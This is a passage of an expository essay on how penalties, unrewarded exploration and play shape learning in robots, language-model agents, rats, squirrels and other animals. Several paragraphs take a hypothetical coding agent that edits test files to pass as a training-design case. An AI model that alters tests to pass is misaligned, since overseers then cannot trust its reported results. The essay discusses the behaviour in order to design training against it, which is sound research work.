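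Nobody had punished these children or told them to stop. The researchers' explanation is that a teacher who knows the toy and shows only one function gives a child reason to think there is nothing else to find. In another condition, the adult gave the same lesson but broke off right afterwards, supposedly to attend to something else. Those children explored more, presumably because the lesson might have been unfinished. Schulz, who worked on the experiment, cites it in *Play* (2025) for the broader point that children explore more when an adult's behaviour suggests there is more to learn.

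If something similar happens in language models, removing penalties may not be enough to make a model explore widely after it has learned from expert demonstrations. The resemblance is loose, because a child infers the teacher's intentions, whereas supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the demonstrated actions. Both processes could still produce a learner that does only what it was shown.

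### Adding the penalty later

Engineers ran into this problem when training walking robots. A robot that uses too much force or moves its joints too abruptly will damage itself, so designers subtract points for effort and jerky movement. If they apply the full penalties from the start of training, the robot may learn to stand still.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robot's first clumsy steps earn 0.1 for progress and lose 0.3 for effort, for a total of −0.2. Standing still earns 0, so training favours it, even though a skilled walk would earn 1 for progress and total 0.7 after the same effort penalty. If the designer multiplies the penalty by 0.1 at first, the clumsy steps total 0.07 and walking becomes more common. Once the robot walks well, the designer can restore the full penalty without making it stop.

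In 2019, Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues used a schedule of this kind to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in simulation. They kept the reward for following movement commands at full strength and multiplied the penalties by a factor that started low and rose towards 1, so the robot learned to move before it learned to move efficiently.

A 2025 project by Xialin He, Runpei Dong and colleagues separates the two stages more sharply. They trained a humanoid robot to get up from the ground. In the first stage, the simulated robot looked for any way of standing up, with few limits on speed or smoothness. In the second, it learned to follow a slower version of the movement it had found, under strict limits, so that a real robot could perform it. It kept the useful sequence of movements but no longer executed it violently. The capability learned in the lightly penalized phase therefore lasted, although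 the designers ensured this by training the second policy to imitate the first.

Language-model developers have delayed penalties too. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with a length penalty when training Kimi k1.5, according to its 2025 report. The penalty compared answers to the same question, adding points for short correct answers and subtracting points for long ones. Moonshot found that the penalty could slow learning early in training, so it first trained the model without the penalty and then applied it at a constant strength. A model that hasn't yet learned to solve hard problems may need long attempts, and a length penalty makes those attempts less likely before they have had a chance to succeed.

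In all of these cases, the designers kept the task reward throughout and postponed a penalty on how the system did its task. These cases offer little support for removing every training signal, or for postponing a penalty on behaviour such as editing tests, which the agent does not need in order to learn honest repairs.

### Penalties that widen exploration

A penalty can also help an agent stop repeating itself. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that tended to get stuck in repetition. In ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, an agent might try the same impossible action until it ran out of steps, or go back and forth between the fridge and the microwave. The researchers subtracted a fortieth of the reward for success whenever an action produced an observation the agent had already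 seen in that attempt.

Two agents started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained with the same settings, except that only one had the penalty. After 100 training steps, both were tested in rooms that neither had seen before.

| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps that repeated an earlier observation | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Different locations visited per attempt | 4.87 | 6.88 |
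| Attempts in which the agent found the object it needed | 64.8% | 85.9% |
| Impossible actions after the first, per attempt | 10.12 | 5.09 |

The penalized agent explored more widely and succeeded more often because it had to reach a state that looked different to avoid the penalty, and couldn't just do nothing or stick to what it knew. The list of past observations also resets with each attempt, so a cupboard that was useless in one attempt isn't off-limits in the next.

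Whether this counts as a penalty depends partly on how the reward is written. Dupty and colleagues show that the total subtracted equals the penalty size times the difference between the number of observations and the number of distinct ones. If attempts have a fixed length, subtracting a point for every repeat is therefore the same as adding a point for every distinct observation and subtracting a constant. The constant doesn't affect the update, so the designer of an unpenalized phase could use the bonus instead. The two differ when the agent can decide when to stop, because a bonus encourages it to keep exploring and a penalty encourages it to finish.

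The evidence comes from a small model in two text environments, and repetition fell much less in the other one, a simulated online shop. The method could also backfire elsewhere. A coding agent that changes a program and reruns the tests may get exactly the same error message. The agent learns from this that the change didn't help, but the rule would penalize it for checking.

A 2025 study by Xinyu Zhu and colleagues tested the two parts of ordinary training separately on math problems. The researchers trained one set of models only to make correct answers more likely, and another only to make wrong answers less likely. To measure variety, they checked how often at least one of many attempts at a problem was correct. Reinforcing correct answers improved the first attempt, but with many attempts the models did worse than before training because their answers had become too similar. Penalizing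 wrong answers improved results across the whole range, up to 256 attempts, and often matched standard methods that combine the two.

This is compatible with the policy-gradient rule, by which scoring 1 for right and 0 for wrong has the same average effect as scoring 0 for right and −1 for wrong, because the two schemes differ in how they treat individual samples. Suppose a model has two correct ways of solving a problem and no longer makes mistakes. Penalizing only errors then produces no further updates, but giving every correct answer a point, without subtracting the group's average, keeps reinforcing whichever method the model happened to use, and over time chance can eliminate the other. Zhu and colleagues cite the fact that updates stop once errors do as one reason for their result. They also note that when a wrong answer loses probability, the alternatives gain it roughly in proportion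 to the probability they already had, so the model keeps most of its existing range.

### What the agent does instead

How a learner can avoid each penalty helps explain the conflicting results. A penalty narrows exploration when the easiest way to avoid it is to do nothing or stay with the familiar, and when avoiding an action also keeps the learner from finding out what it would have led to. The bees and the walking robot fit this description. A penalty widens exploration when the learner has to try something different to escape it, as in the household simulation. Penalizing a specific wrong answer also tends to preserve variety, because many other answers remain open.

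By this reasoning, subtracting a point for every failed test run would be a poor choice early in training, since the coding agent could avoid the penalty by not running the tests. Subtracting a point for altering a test file should do much less harm, because the agent can still try every honest repair. But the agent might overgeneralise and stop opening test files at all, much as the beekeepers avoided every spotted bee. A designer could check for this by comparing how often the agent reads the tests before and after the penalty begins.

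Another remedy is to keep the penalty but show the agent what the actions it avoids would have done. The beekeepers who saw what the avoided bees would have done mostly learned the correct rule with the penalty still in force. Such feedback is rare in life, but the designer of a sandbox can provide it by saving the sandbox's state, running the action the agent avoided and training the agent to predict the result. This would give the agent the missing evidence without rewarding the avoided action. The early-experience method of Zhang and colleagues comes close to this.

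## Knowledge gained before any reward is given

An agent can learn what its actions lead to without a reward. In principle it could learn its way around an environment first and find out later what it is supposed to do there. Psychologists tested this idea on rats almost a century ago, when many of them believed that animals learn only behaviour that rewards strengthen.

### The maze experiments

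In 1929, Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with six choice points. One group found food at the end from the first day. A second group found none for the first six days and ate in their home cages a couple of hours after each run. Over those six days, the second group turned into blind alleys only slightly less often. Food appeared in their maze on the seventh day, and soon afterward their errors fell steeply to about the first group's level.

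Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik followed in 1930 with a maze of 14 choice points. Some of their rats always found food, some never did, and some found it only from day 11 on. In this last group, errors dropped sharply on day 12. These rats had finished only one rewarded run by then, which is hardly enough to learn 14 turns, so they must have learned most of the route earlier. In a figure from a Macmillan psychology textbook, they seem to make fewer errors over the last week than the rats that had found food every day.

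This is latent learning, which happens without reward and shows only once a reward is introduced. For ten days the rats apparently had much of the capability to run the maze well but little disposition to do so, because there was no reward at the end.

*Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (2025) reports a similar effect in mice, which learned a rewarded task in virtual corridors faster if they had first spent ten days running through those corridors without rewards.

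### Was the exploration really unrewarded?

The rats that never found food still improved a little. *Tell me why*, a review of research on episodic memory, attributes this to the small reward of getting out of the maze, which was present from the start. Exploring may itself be rewarding. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues gave mice free access to a branching maze. Mice that weren't thirsty spent nearly half their time in it, despite having nothing obvious to gain there. Thirsty mice that had just drunk from the maze's water port wandered back into the maze 90% of the time instead of waiting for the port to work again.

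*Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviews 48 introductory psychology textbooks. One persistent error it identifies is the claim that latent learning experiments prove reinforcement is unnecessary for learning. A behaviourist could argue that escaping the maze weakly reinforced the correct turns, and that the food then gave the rats a reason to use what they had learned.

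An experiment by Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt is harder to explain in that way. They let rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty run through a Y-shaped maze with food in one arm and water in the other. Whichever arm a rat chose, the experimenters rewarded it by moving it to a cage with other rats. The rats later returned to the maze either hungry or thirsty, and on the first run they tended to choose the arm that had what they now needed. They couldn't have learned which arm contained the food from a reward that was the same for both.

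Another objection is that the rats may just have got used to the maze. A frightened rat makes mistakes, and a few uneventful days would calm it down even if it learned nothing about the layout. When rats have had only a short time in a maze, this can explain all of their improvement. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* describes an experiment by Karn and Munn that compared kinds of exposure. Two of their five groups only got used to confinement, while another explored for five days, ending each trial at the empty spot where the reward would later be. The kind of exposure had a significant effect on how well the rats learned afterwards. Activity in the maze isn't enough by itself either, since rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in spatial memory, explored more than healthy rats but showed no latent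 learning.

So the maze experiments show that a phase without the task's reward can leave knowledge that helps with the task, though they don't show learning in the absence of every reward. Learning without the task's reward is the more relevant case for an exploratory training phase, because designers can remove that reward more easily than they can rule out every other incentive.

### Exploring first and planning later

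In 2020, Chi Jin, Akshay Krishnamurthy, Max Simchowitz and Tiancheng Yu formalized this idea as reward-free exploration. The agent acts in an environment with S states and A possible actions, in episodes of H steps. It sees which state each action leads to but receives no reward. Afterwards, someone supplies a reward function, and the agent must compute a policy using only the data it has already collected. With high probability, the policy's expected total reward must be within ε of the best possible for every reward function at once.

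Ignoring constants and logarithms, their algorithm needs at most about

H⁵ × S² × A / ε²

episodes of exploration. They also proved that no algorithm can do better in the worst case than something proportional to H²S²A/ε².

For each state in turn, the algorithm trains a policy to reach that state as often as possible, by giving a reward of 1 for reaching it. It then picks among all these policies at random, records where each action leads, and estimates the probabilities of moving from one state to another. States that the agent can hardly ever reach don't matter much, because they can't contribute much to any reward. Once it is given a reward function, the algorithm plans backwards from the last step. So "reward-free" exploration still uses rewards internally, but they are unrelated to the later task.

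The S² comes from not knowing the reward in advance. If the agent knows the reward, it only needs to estimate how good the outcome of each action is on average, which is one number. If any reward might come later, it needs to estimate the whole distribution over S possible next states, which takes about S times as much data. Rosenberg's labyrinth has 127 places and at most three moves from each, so with ε = 0.1, S²A/ε² is about 4.8 million, while SA/ε² is about 38,000, before any factors of H.

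These are worst-case figures for environments where the same action can have different results. In the labyrinth, each move always leads to the same place, so an agent could learn the entire layout just by trying each of the 252 possible moves once.

The guarantee also requires a limited number of states that the agent can tell apart, and an environment that stays the same after the reward arrives. A language-model agent reads screens and files that have far too many possible versions to visit them all, so it has to generalise from the few it has seen, and the bound doesn't cover how well it generalises. Jin and colleagues' algorithm also keeps only its estimates and computes a new policy from scratch, so no habit from the exploration can carry over. A language model holds its knowledge and its policy in the same weights, so dispositions formed during exploration could persist.

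### Language models without rewards

Xiong and colleagues made the most direct attempt to find latent learning in language models. They trained six Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on school and competition mathematics. Some models received a reward for each correct answer throughout. Others began with the "unrewarded" phase, in which every answer gets the same advantage, and then trained with the reward. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on six tests.

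| Model | Before training | Unrewarded phase only | Reward only | Unrewarded phase, then reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

Every model improved during the phase without rewards, and every model did better with both phases than with the reward alone, by 0.4 to 3.1 points. The consistency is encouraging, but the differences are small. Two of the six tests are short, with 30 questions in one and 40 in the other, but they count as much towards the average as the longer ones. The largest gain, 3.1 points for the smallest Qwen model, comes mostly from five extra correct answers on those two tests. If both tests are excluded, five of the models still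 do 0.6 to 1.8 points better with both phases than with the reward alone, but Llama 3B does about 2.5 points worse.

The comparison may also favour the two-phase models because Xiong and colleagues used 500 steps for each kind of training, so a model that completed both phases would have had twice as much training as one trained only with the reward. They also report each model's best average, and choosing the best result on the same tests tends to inflate all the scores.

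The gains during the unrewarded phase are larger, especially for the Llama models, but they may not be mainly gains in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, Llama 8B rose from 23.0% to 64.4% without any reward. Its starting score was only about half that of the smaller Llama 3B, which had 45.6%. Meta, which makes the Llama models, had reported 84.5% for the 8B model, using a prompt with eight worked examples. The 8B model probably started low because it often gave its answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't read, or didn't reach an answer at all, rather than because it couldn't do the arithmetic.

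The prompts fit this explanation. The Qwen training prompts included an instruction to put the final answer in a marked box, while the Llama prompts didn't specify a format. The Qwen models gained only 2.4 to 3.0 points on average from the unrewarded phase, compared with 4.3 to 12.9 for the Llama models, and Qwen 7B's score on GSM8K fell from 91.6% to 91.0%. Format probably doesn't explain all of the gains, since Qwen 7B still gained 3.8 points on a 500-question test of harder problems. People could check this by rereading the answers from before and after the phase and counting how many were correct regardless of format.

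Xiong and colleagues also trained two Qwen models that can read images to operate computers and phones. On GUI-Odyssey, a set of phone tasks, the unrewarded phase raised the smaller model's rate of choosing the right type of action, such as a click or a scroll, from 38.3% to 67.3%. But the share of steps it got completely right rose only from 27.3% to 31.4%. Again, the model seems to have learned which kinds of response are acceptable more than it learned the task. After training with rewards, however, the smaller model got 41.4% of steps right if it had gone through the unrewarded phase and 34.8% if it hadn't. That difference is more than twice the largest average gain in mathematics. For the larger model, the figures were 41.4% and 38.3%.

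They also tried a Llama model that reads images as well as text, but they couldn't train it because it consistently refused the screen instructions, and this kind of phase can only reinforce what a model already does.

The comparison with rats is weaker than the paper suggests. Tolman's rats hardly improved until the food arrived, whereas most of these models improved during the unrewarded phase. The rats also got information from the maze, because every blind alley showed them where a turn led. In the mathematics runs, the model received no outside information about its answers. An unrewarded phase like this can make some of the model's existing ways of answering more common, but it is hard to see how it could teach the model a new fact.

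### Learning from the results of actions

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang and colleagues let the environment respond. Their starting point is imitation, in which the model learns to choose an expert's action in each situation, or state. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

imitation loss = −Σ log π(expert action | state)

where the sum runs over all the expert's steps. The loss is small when the model gives the expert's actions a high probability. But a model trained in this way never finds out what would have happened if it had done something else, so it can easily get lost after its first mistake.

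To fill this gap, the model also tries actions of its own along the demonstrations. One method, which the researchers call implicit world modelling, trains it to predict the results:

prediction loss = −Σ log p(next state | state, action tried)

After one pass through this data, the model trains on the expert's actions as usual. The total number of updates is the same as for imitation alone, so any improvement over imitation doesn't come from longer training.

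The other method, self-reflection, has a language model compare the results and explain why the expert's action was better. In an online shop, for instance, the explanation might be that a red shirt costs $30 and the customer's limit is $20, while the blue one costs $15. The agent then learns to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action:

reflection loss = −Σ log p(explanation, expert action | state)

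The two methods provide different amounts of guidance. The prediction loss trains the model to predict what each action leads to, whether or not the action is useful. Self-reflection assumes that the expert was right and prompts the model to explain why. It is therefore closer to correction by a teacher than to a rat's unrewarded exploration of the maze.

The researchers tested both methods with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters in eight environments, including a simulated household, a science laboratory, travel planning, customer service and websites. Both methods beat imitation in all 24 combinations of model and environment. The researchers report an average improvement of 9.6 percentage points, but averaging the results for all the combinations gives a gain of about 5.0 points for prediction and 6.5 for self-reflection. Choosing the better method for each combination raises the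 average only to about 7.2 points.

Some of this knowledge carried over to new settings. In the household, the 8-billion-parameter model trained by imitation succeeded on 80.5% of familiar kinds of tasks but only 63.3% of tasks outside its training. Adding prediction raised these rates to 85.9% and 78.1%, which narrowed the gap from 17.2 percentage points to 7.8.

Another comparison suggests that the results of the actions mattered, not just the extra reasoning. The researchers trained a model on explanations of the expert's actions that it had written without trying any alternatives. In the online shop, its success rate was 25.0%, compared with 47.3% for plain imitation and 58.2% for self-reflection based on observed results. Zhang and colleagues say that the untested explanations often referred to tools or facts that didn't exist. But they kept only explanations that led to the expert's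 action, which left little data and may account for part of the drop.

They then trained the agents with rewards in three of the environments, using the same settings and number of steps for every starting point. Agents with early experience finished up to 6.4 points ahead of those that had started from imitation alone. The gap grew during reward training in the household environment, while in the others it sometimes narrowed but never reversed. Models that went straight to reward training, without demonstrations or early experience, performed worst, and their training was unstable.

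Both methods depend on expert demonstrations, from 45 for travel planning to 3,553 for household tasks. The demonstrations determine where exploration starts, and the agent also learns the expert's actions directly from them. The agent mostly learns about places one step away from a path an expert has already shown to be good. An agent exploring a website without demonstrations might spend most of its time on pages that no task will need.

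### What seeking reward does to the map

Once an agent knows where the reward is, it has less reason to go anywhere else. In *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects an agent's knowledge. They simulated Rosenberg's labyrinth, with a reward at one of its dead ends, and trained a small network to predict where each move leads and how likely the agent is to find a reward there.

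The agent normally explores, favouring the moves it expects to learn most from. At each exploratory step, it switches with probability p to seeking reward, heading for the places where it predicts reward until it reaches the right one. It then has to explore for at least seven steps. Only p differs between agents, but it changes which parts of the maze they visit and so the experience they can learn from.

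Agents with higher p learned the layout more slowly and made worse final predictions. Purely exploratory agents learned it best but took a long time to reach the reward, since nothing made them go back to it. Agents with p between about 0.025 and 0.05 reached the reward fastest. Agents with much higher p were slower, and many never learned where the reward was, because they followed an incomplete map and rarely saw anything that would correct it. This resembles the beekeepers' learning trap, except that these agents faced no penalty.

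Exploration also affected how the network represented the maze. In exploratory agents, the internal states followed the maze's branching structure and clearly separated moves towards the dead ends from moves back towards the entrance. This structure was weaker in reward-driven agents. When Shilova and colleagues trained the same network on the recorded paths of real mice, the paths of mice that had explored widely produced more orderly internal states. That result is only a correlation, since nobody controlled how much the mice explored, and it describes a model trained on their movements, not their brains.

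Rats with a strong need can show a similar narrowing. In a 1946 experiment, Spence and Lippitt let thirsty rats run through a Y-shaped maze with water in one arm and food in the other. When the rats later came back hungry, they still ran to the water. Unlike the rats with no pressing need in the earlier experiment, these rats apparently had not noticed where the food was, or at least could not use what they had noticed.

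Both findings favour exploring before a strong reward dominates behaviour. However, Shilova and colleagues' maze contained a reward from the beginning, so they compared different mixtures of exploring and reward-seeking, not a phase of one followed by a phase of the other. Their set-up could easily test that sequence with two agents, one that explores with p at zero before switching to a high value and one that has the high value from the start. If the first agent still predicted the layout better after many rewarded runs, its early knowledge would have survived a long period in which it mostly used a single route.

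### Which knowledge lasts

An early gain lasts if the model learned something that reward training would be slow to teach. Llama 8B gained 12.9 points in mathematics from the unrewarded phase, but after reward training it was only 0.7 points ahead of the same model trained with rewards alone. This is what one would expect if most of the original gain came from learning the answer format. Reward training soon teaches the format anyway, because an answer that the scoring program can't read gets no reward.

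Knowledge of what actions lead to is different, because an agent can learn something at every step by predicting the result of each action. It learns much less about which of its 20 or 30 actions mattered from a single score at the end of a long household task. This is probably why the early-experience agents kept their lead. It also fits the result with the rats, which needed only one meal to start using what they had learned in ten days of wandering.

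Such knowledge stays useful only if the environment stays the same and the later reward gives the agent a use for it. Blodgett's rats had to run the maze they had explored, and Zhang and colleagues' agents trained with rewards in the environments they had explored. These experiments don't show what happens to knowledge that later training never uses. In a neural network, later updates could gradually overwrite it, or it could remain unused.

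This knowledge also doesn't favour one goal over another. Jin and colleagues' guarantee covers every reward function, including ones that nobody should want an agent to pursue. What the coding agent learns about its scoring script would help it find the relevant tests quickly when repairing programs, but would help just as much with editing the tests. If the agent has learned only to predict results, the phase hasn't necessarily made it more inclined to do either, and later rewards will largely determine which it does.

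## What juvenile play leaves behind in adult animals

Tolman's rats learned the layout of a maze by exploring it for ten days. Play is a longer and more varied kind of exploration. Young animals can spend a fifth of their time playing while their brains are still developing, so play could have lasting effects well beyond knowledge of a particular place.

Biologists look for lasting effects of play by comparing adults that played a lot when young with adults that played little, or by keeping young animals from playing and testing them as adults. The comparisons have mostly failed to show that play makes animals better fighters or hunters, but preventing play has changed the brains and behaviour of rats.

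### Four accounts of what play is for

Play uses energy and can be dangerous. Lee (2015), in *Play linked to sluggish growth in infant monkeys*, puts play at no more than 9% of a kitten's daily energy use, but notes that seals playing in the surf are easy prey for sharks. Natural selection should have eliminated play unless play, or a trait linked to it, brought some benefit. Researchers have proposed more than 30 benefits, but four broad accounts cover most of the debate.

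The oldest explanation of play is Karl Groos's argument, made in the 1890s, that young animals play to practice what they will need to do as adults. The form of play fits this idea, since lion cubs stalk and pounce while antelope fawns gallop. If Groos was right, animals that play-fight more when young should be better fighters as adults.

In 2001, Marek Špinka, Ruth Newberry and Marc Bekoff proposed that play is training for the unexpected. St John Wallis, Mendl and colleagues (2025) explain in *From welfare indicator to welfare contributor* that playing animals often handicap themselves, for instance by moving in odd ways or giving up an advantage in a play fight, and then have to recover. On this account, play should help an animal cope with new situations, but it need not improve any particular skill.

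Sergio and Vivien Pellis developed a third account from their work on rats. They think play tunes the prefrontal cortex, which helps an animal hold back unsuitable responses. *Play fighting and the development of the social brain* (2023) argues that play fighting improves a set of skills that rats can use in many situations, social or otherwise, rather than training specific movements. Rats can make the basic movements of play without a cortex, but according to *The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior*, they need the prefrontal areas to adjust their play to what a partner does and who the partner is.

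Finally, play may be a by-product of a useful urge to explore. Jean-Baptiste Leca, who studies monkeys that play with stones, suggests in Knowable Magazine that many young animals have this urge, and that it spills over into play when they have time and energy to spare. In that case, play might have no lasting effect.

These accounts can all be partly true. They differ in where an effect ought to show up, which makes it possible to test them.

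### Fighters and hunters

Meerkats, small mongooses that live in groups, are a good species for testing the practice account. Few of them get to breed, so winning a serious fight for the dominant position matters enormously. In Natural History's *Meerkats At Play* (2007), the zoologist Lynda Sharpe describes following 45 pups from eight litters in the Kalahari Desert. Some pups played twice as much as their littermates.

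Playing more did not make meerkats better fighters. Sharpe (2005), in *Play and social relationships in the meerkat (Suricata suricatta)*, reports that the animals that won dominance had played no more often as youngsters than the littermates they defeated, and had won no more of their play fights. Comparing littermates is sensible because they grow up in the same group with much the same food. But few pups win a dominant position, so this result probably comes from far fewer than 45 animals.

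Sharpe also found no sign that play helped meerkats get along. Pups were just as likely to attack each other over food within ten minutes of playing together as at other times. More playful meerkats didn't babysit more or stay longer in the group, and when they left, they didn't tend to leave with their favourite playmates.

In experiments published in 1980, Tim Caro found that cats that had played with objects as kittens were no better at catching prey as adults. Knowable Magazine also describes a 2020 study of captive Asian small-clawed otters, which juggle stones. The keenest jugglers were no better than other otters at getting food out of a tennis ball or a jar with a screw-top lid. Leca has also seen no evidence that stone play helps macaques learn to crack nuts.

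*Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context* reports that young orangutans at Suaq, where orangutans regularly use sticks as tools, keep playing with objects to a later age, as one would expect if the play were practice. However, this doesn't show that the ones that play more become better with tools.

### Agility and its cost

The evidence is better for general physical skill. In *Locomotor play drives motor skill acquisition at the expense of growth*, Berghänel, Schülke and Ostner (2015) studied wild Assamese macaques and used photographs to measure how fast they grew. Young monkeys that spent more time running, leaping and climbing in play acquired motor skills sooner but grew more slowly. Even when food was only moderately scarce, differences in play accounted for up to half of the variation in growth. Lee, who was not one of the researchers, describes the effect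 as 30% slower growth.

The researchers only observed the monkeys, so the study can't quite establish that play causes the improvement in skill, as Lee says it does. Better feeding is the most obvious alternative explanation, but it doesn't work here because better-fed monkeys should have grown faster than the others, and the playful ones didn't. A more plausible alternative is that some monkeys are more active in everything they do, and would have burned the energy and learned to leap early with or without play.

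Acquiring a skill sooner also doesn't mean ending up more skilled, and the slower monkeys may well have caught up. The study did find a longer-lasting difference in size. Males played more and grew less than females, and the resulting difference lasted until the age at which females mature.

Wild chimpanzees show a similar pattern. *The relationship between social play and developmental milestones* uses 33 years of records from Tanzania. Infants that spent more of their time in social play started riding on their mothers' backs and travelling independently at younger ages.

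Belding's ground squirrels do most of their playing as juveniles, in the two weeks after they first come above ground. Scott Nunes and colleagues tested the squirrels' motor skills at the beginning and end of that period. *Play behavior and motor development in juvenile Belding's ground squirrels (Spermophilus beldingi)* (2004) reports that skills improved more in squirrels that played more often, and that squirrels with many play partners ended up more skilled than those with few. But heavier squirrels also played more, so better nutrition may explain some of the difference.

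A later review, *Multiple benefits of juvenile play* (Nunes and Monroy Montemayor, 2023), describes the benefit as general motor skill. This claim is weaker than Groos's, because a squirrel with better balance could be better at many things without having rehearsed any of them.

### Facing something new

If play prepares animals for the unexpected, playful animals should cope better in unfamiliar places. Marks, Vizconde and colleagues (2017), in *Play behavior and responses to novel situations in juvenile ground squirrels*, put young squirrels in an unfamiliar arena near the beginning and again near the end of the play period. Those that played with others at medium or high rates became bolder and more exploratory, and their escape times fell more than those of the least playful squirrels. Playing alone made no detectable difference.

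This was another correlation, so Ryan, Kuan and Nunes (2024) ran an experiment in the wild, reported in *Disruption of social play influences development of caution in juvenile ground squirrels*. They randomly assigned 21 litters to three groups. In the first group, an observer walked towards the young squirrels whenever they played and kept walking until they stopped playing. In the second, the observer walked through the area every five minutes but waited for any play to finish first. The observer left the third group alone.

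To measure caution, a person walked towards each squirrel and recorded the distances at which it noticed them and fled. The 115 squirrels that completed the study generally became more cautious over the two weeks. The fleeing distance increased significantly less in squirrels whose play the observer had interrupted. The noticing distance also tended to increase less in these squirrels, but the difference was not statistically significant.

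The squirrels whose play was interrupted may have got used to being approached, because the observer interrupted play by walking towards them at one metre per second and the test of caution used the same approach. Ryan and colleagues note that walking past the second group had no such effect, but those squirrels had much less experience of somebody heading straight for them. Repeating the test with a model hawk would help to separate the two explanations.

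The squirrels' last test also came at the end of the play period, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasted. *Social Play Predicts Docility in Juvenile Ground Squirrels* (Hurst-Hopf and Nunes, 2018) provides a little evidence on this point. How often squirrels had played as juveniles predicted how docile they were as yearlings, after a winter of hibernation. The researchers note that they did not establish that play affected docility.

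### Stopping rats from playing

Rats provide stronger evidence because researchers can control how they grow up. Researchers traditionally kept young rats alone during the weeks when they would normally play. Isolation deprives the rats of company as well as play, and it is stressful, so researchers can't tell which of these caused the changes in the adults.

*Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior* describes a way around this. The researchers divided cages with a sheet of clear plastic that had 98 holes, each 1.5 centimetres across. The rats on either side could see, hear, smell and touch each other through the sheet, but they couldn't wrestle. Other rats lived alone or in ordinary pairs. In one version the barrier was in place from day 26 to day 40 of life, and in another from day 21 to day 45. Afterwards all the rats lived in normal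 groups, and most of the tests took place weeks later, when they were adults. The study used 196 rats.

The males behind the barrier were less sexually active as adults. After the shorter deprivation, they mounted females at a lower rate than normally raised males did. After the longer one, about 40% of them failed to ejaculate in either of two tests, compared with the expected 10% of ordinary male rats. Males raised alone had similar problems. Females' sexual behaviour did not change.

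The word "indispensable" in the paper's title is too strong, since about 60% of the males with the longer deprivation did ejaculate. The groups were also small, with at most 14 males each. And it's unclear from counts of mounts whether these males were less able to mate, which would be a missing capability, or less inclined to, which would be a changed disposition.

Aggression depended more on whether the rats had company. Males raised alone were clearly more aggressive towards an intruder than normal males. Males raised behind the barrier fell between the two groups, and their difference from normal males narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Anxiety, memory for objects and recognition of other rats were unaffected in both sexes. Some effects also seem to fade. Young rats still living behind barriers were slower than others to free a trapped cagemate, but only for the first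 six days of testing.

Another method is to house a young rat with adults, which provide company but don't play with juveniles. In *Plasticity in the prefrontal cortex of adult rats*, Heather Bell and colleagues compared young rats living with one or three siblings to those living with one or three adults. But Stark, Brinkman and colleagues (2022) caution in *Atypical play experiences in the juvenile period has an impact* that sharing a cage with an adult may also be stressful.

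### What changes in the brain

Stark and colleagues describe a common finding about neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex of rats. In rats that play normally, these neurons lose some branches of their dendrites, the fibres that receive signals, as the animal matures. In rats that play little or not at all, they keep more of these branches. The extra branches seem to be a sign that the usual pruning did not happen, and they are not an advantage.

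Bijlsma, Omrani and colleagues (2022), in *Social play behavior is critical for the development of prefrontal inhibitory synapses*, also found a change in the connections between neurons. They prevented young male rats from playing with peers between 21 and 42 days of age, then let them live with other rats until adulthood. In slices of the adults' brains, cells in the medial prefrontal cortex received weaker inhibitory signals, which make a cell less likely to fire, but normal excitatory signals, which make it more likely to fire.

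These changes lasted through weeks of ordinary social life, so they were persistent in at least the weakest sense. In *Social play behavior shapes the development of prefrontal inhibition* (2023), Bijlsma, Vanderschuren and Wierenga report that inhibition weakened in the medial prefrontal cortex while the rats were deprived of play, but in the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex only after the deprivation had ended. Examining the orbitofrontal cortex on the last day of deprivation would therefore have shown no effect there.

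How these changes affect behaviour is less clear. Bijlsma and Omrani's team tested flexibility with a probabilistic reversal task, in which one option is usually rewarded, the other usually isn't, and the two occasionally swap. A rat has to notice the swap without being misled by an occasional unlucky result. The play-deprived rats completed more reversals than normal rats, but this may not mean they were more flexible, because they used a simpler strategy and earned about the same number of rewards.

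St John Wallis and colleagues interpret this as poorer flexibility, because the play-deprived rats tended to repeat their choices instead of responding to feedback. That may be right, but persistence can be useful in this task. In many versions, the better and worse options swap after the rat has chosen the better one several times in a row, so a rat that sticks with it despite an occasional missed reward will reach the next swap sooner. The safest conclusion is that play changed how the rats made decisions, since the task doesn't show that it improved those decisions.

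Risk during play may matter too. In *Opportunities for risk-taking during play alters cognitive performance and prefrontal inhibitory signalling* (2024), Bijlsma, Birza and colleagues gave half of their young rats daily access to a riskier play environment. As adults, these rats performed differently on tests of flexibility, and the males were better at holding back a response. This fits the tuning account and the idea that animals benefit from getting into and out of difficulties equally well.

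### How much play is enough

Rats may get some of the benefit from only a little play. When Bijlsma and Omrani's team allowed otherwise deprived rats one hour of play a day, the rats' performance on the reversal task partly recovered, but their inhibitory signals did not recover. Either the synapses take more play to recover than the behaviour does, or the weaker signals are not the main cause of the change in behaviour.

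In the unfamiliar arena, the clearest difference was between the least playful squirrels and all the rest, and Marks and colleagues suggest that a minimum amount of play may be enough for some of its benefits. Sergio Pellis told Knowable Magazine much the same about rodents in general.

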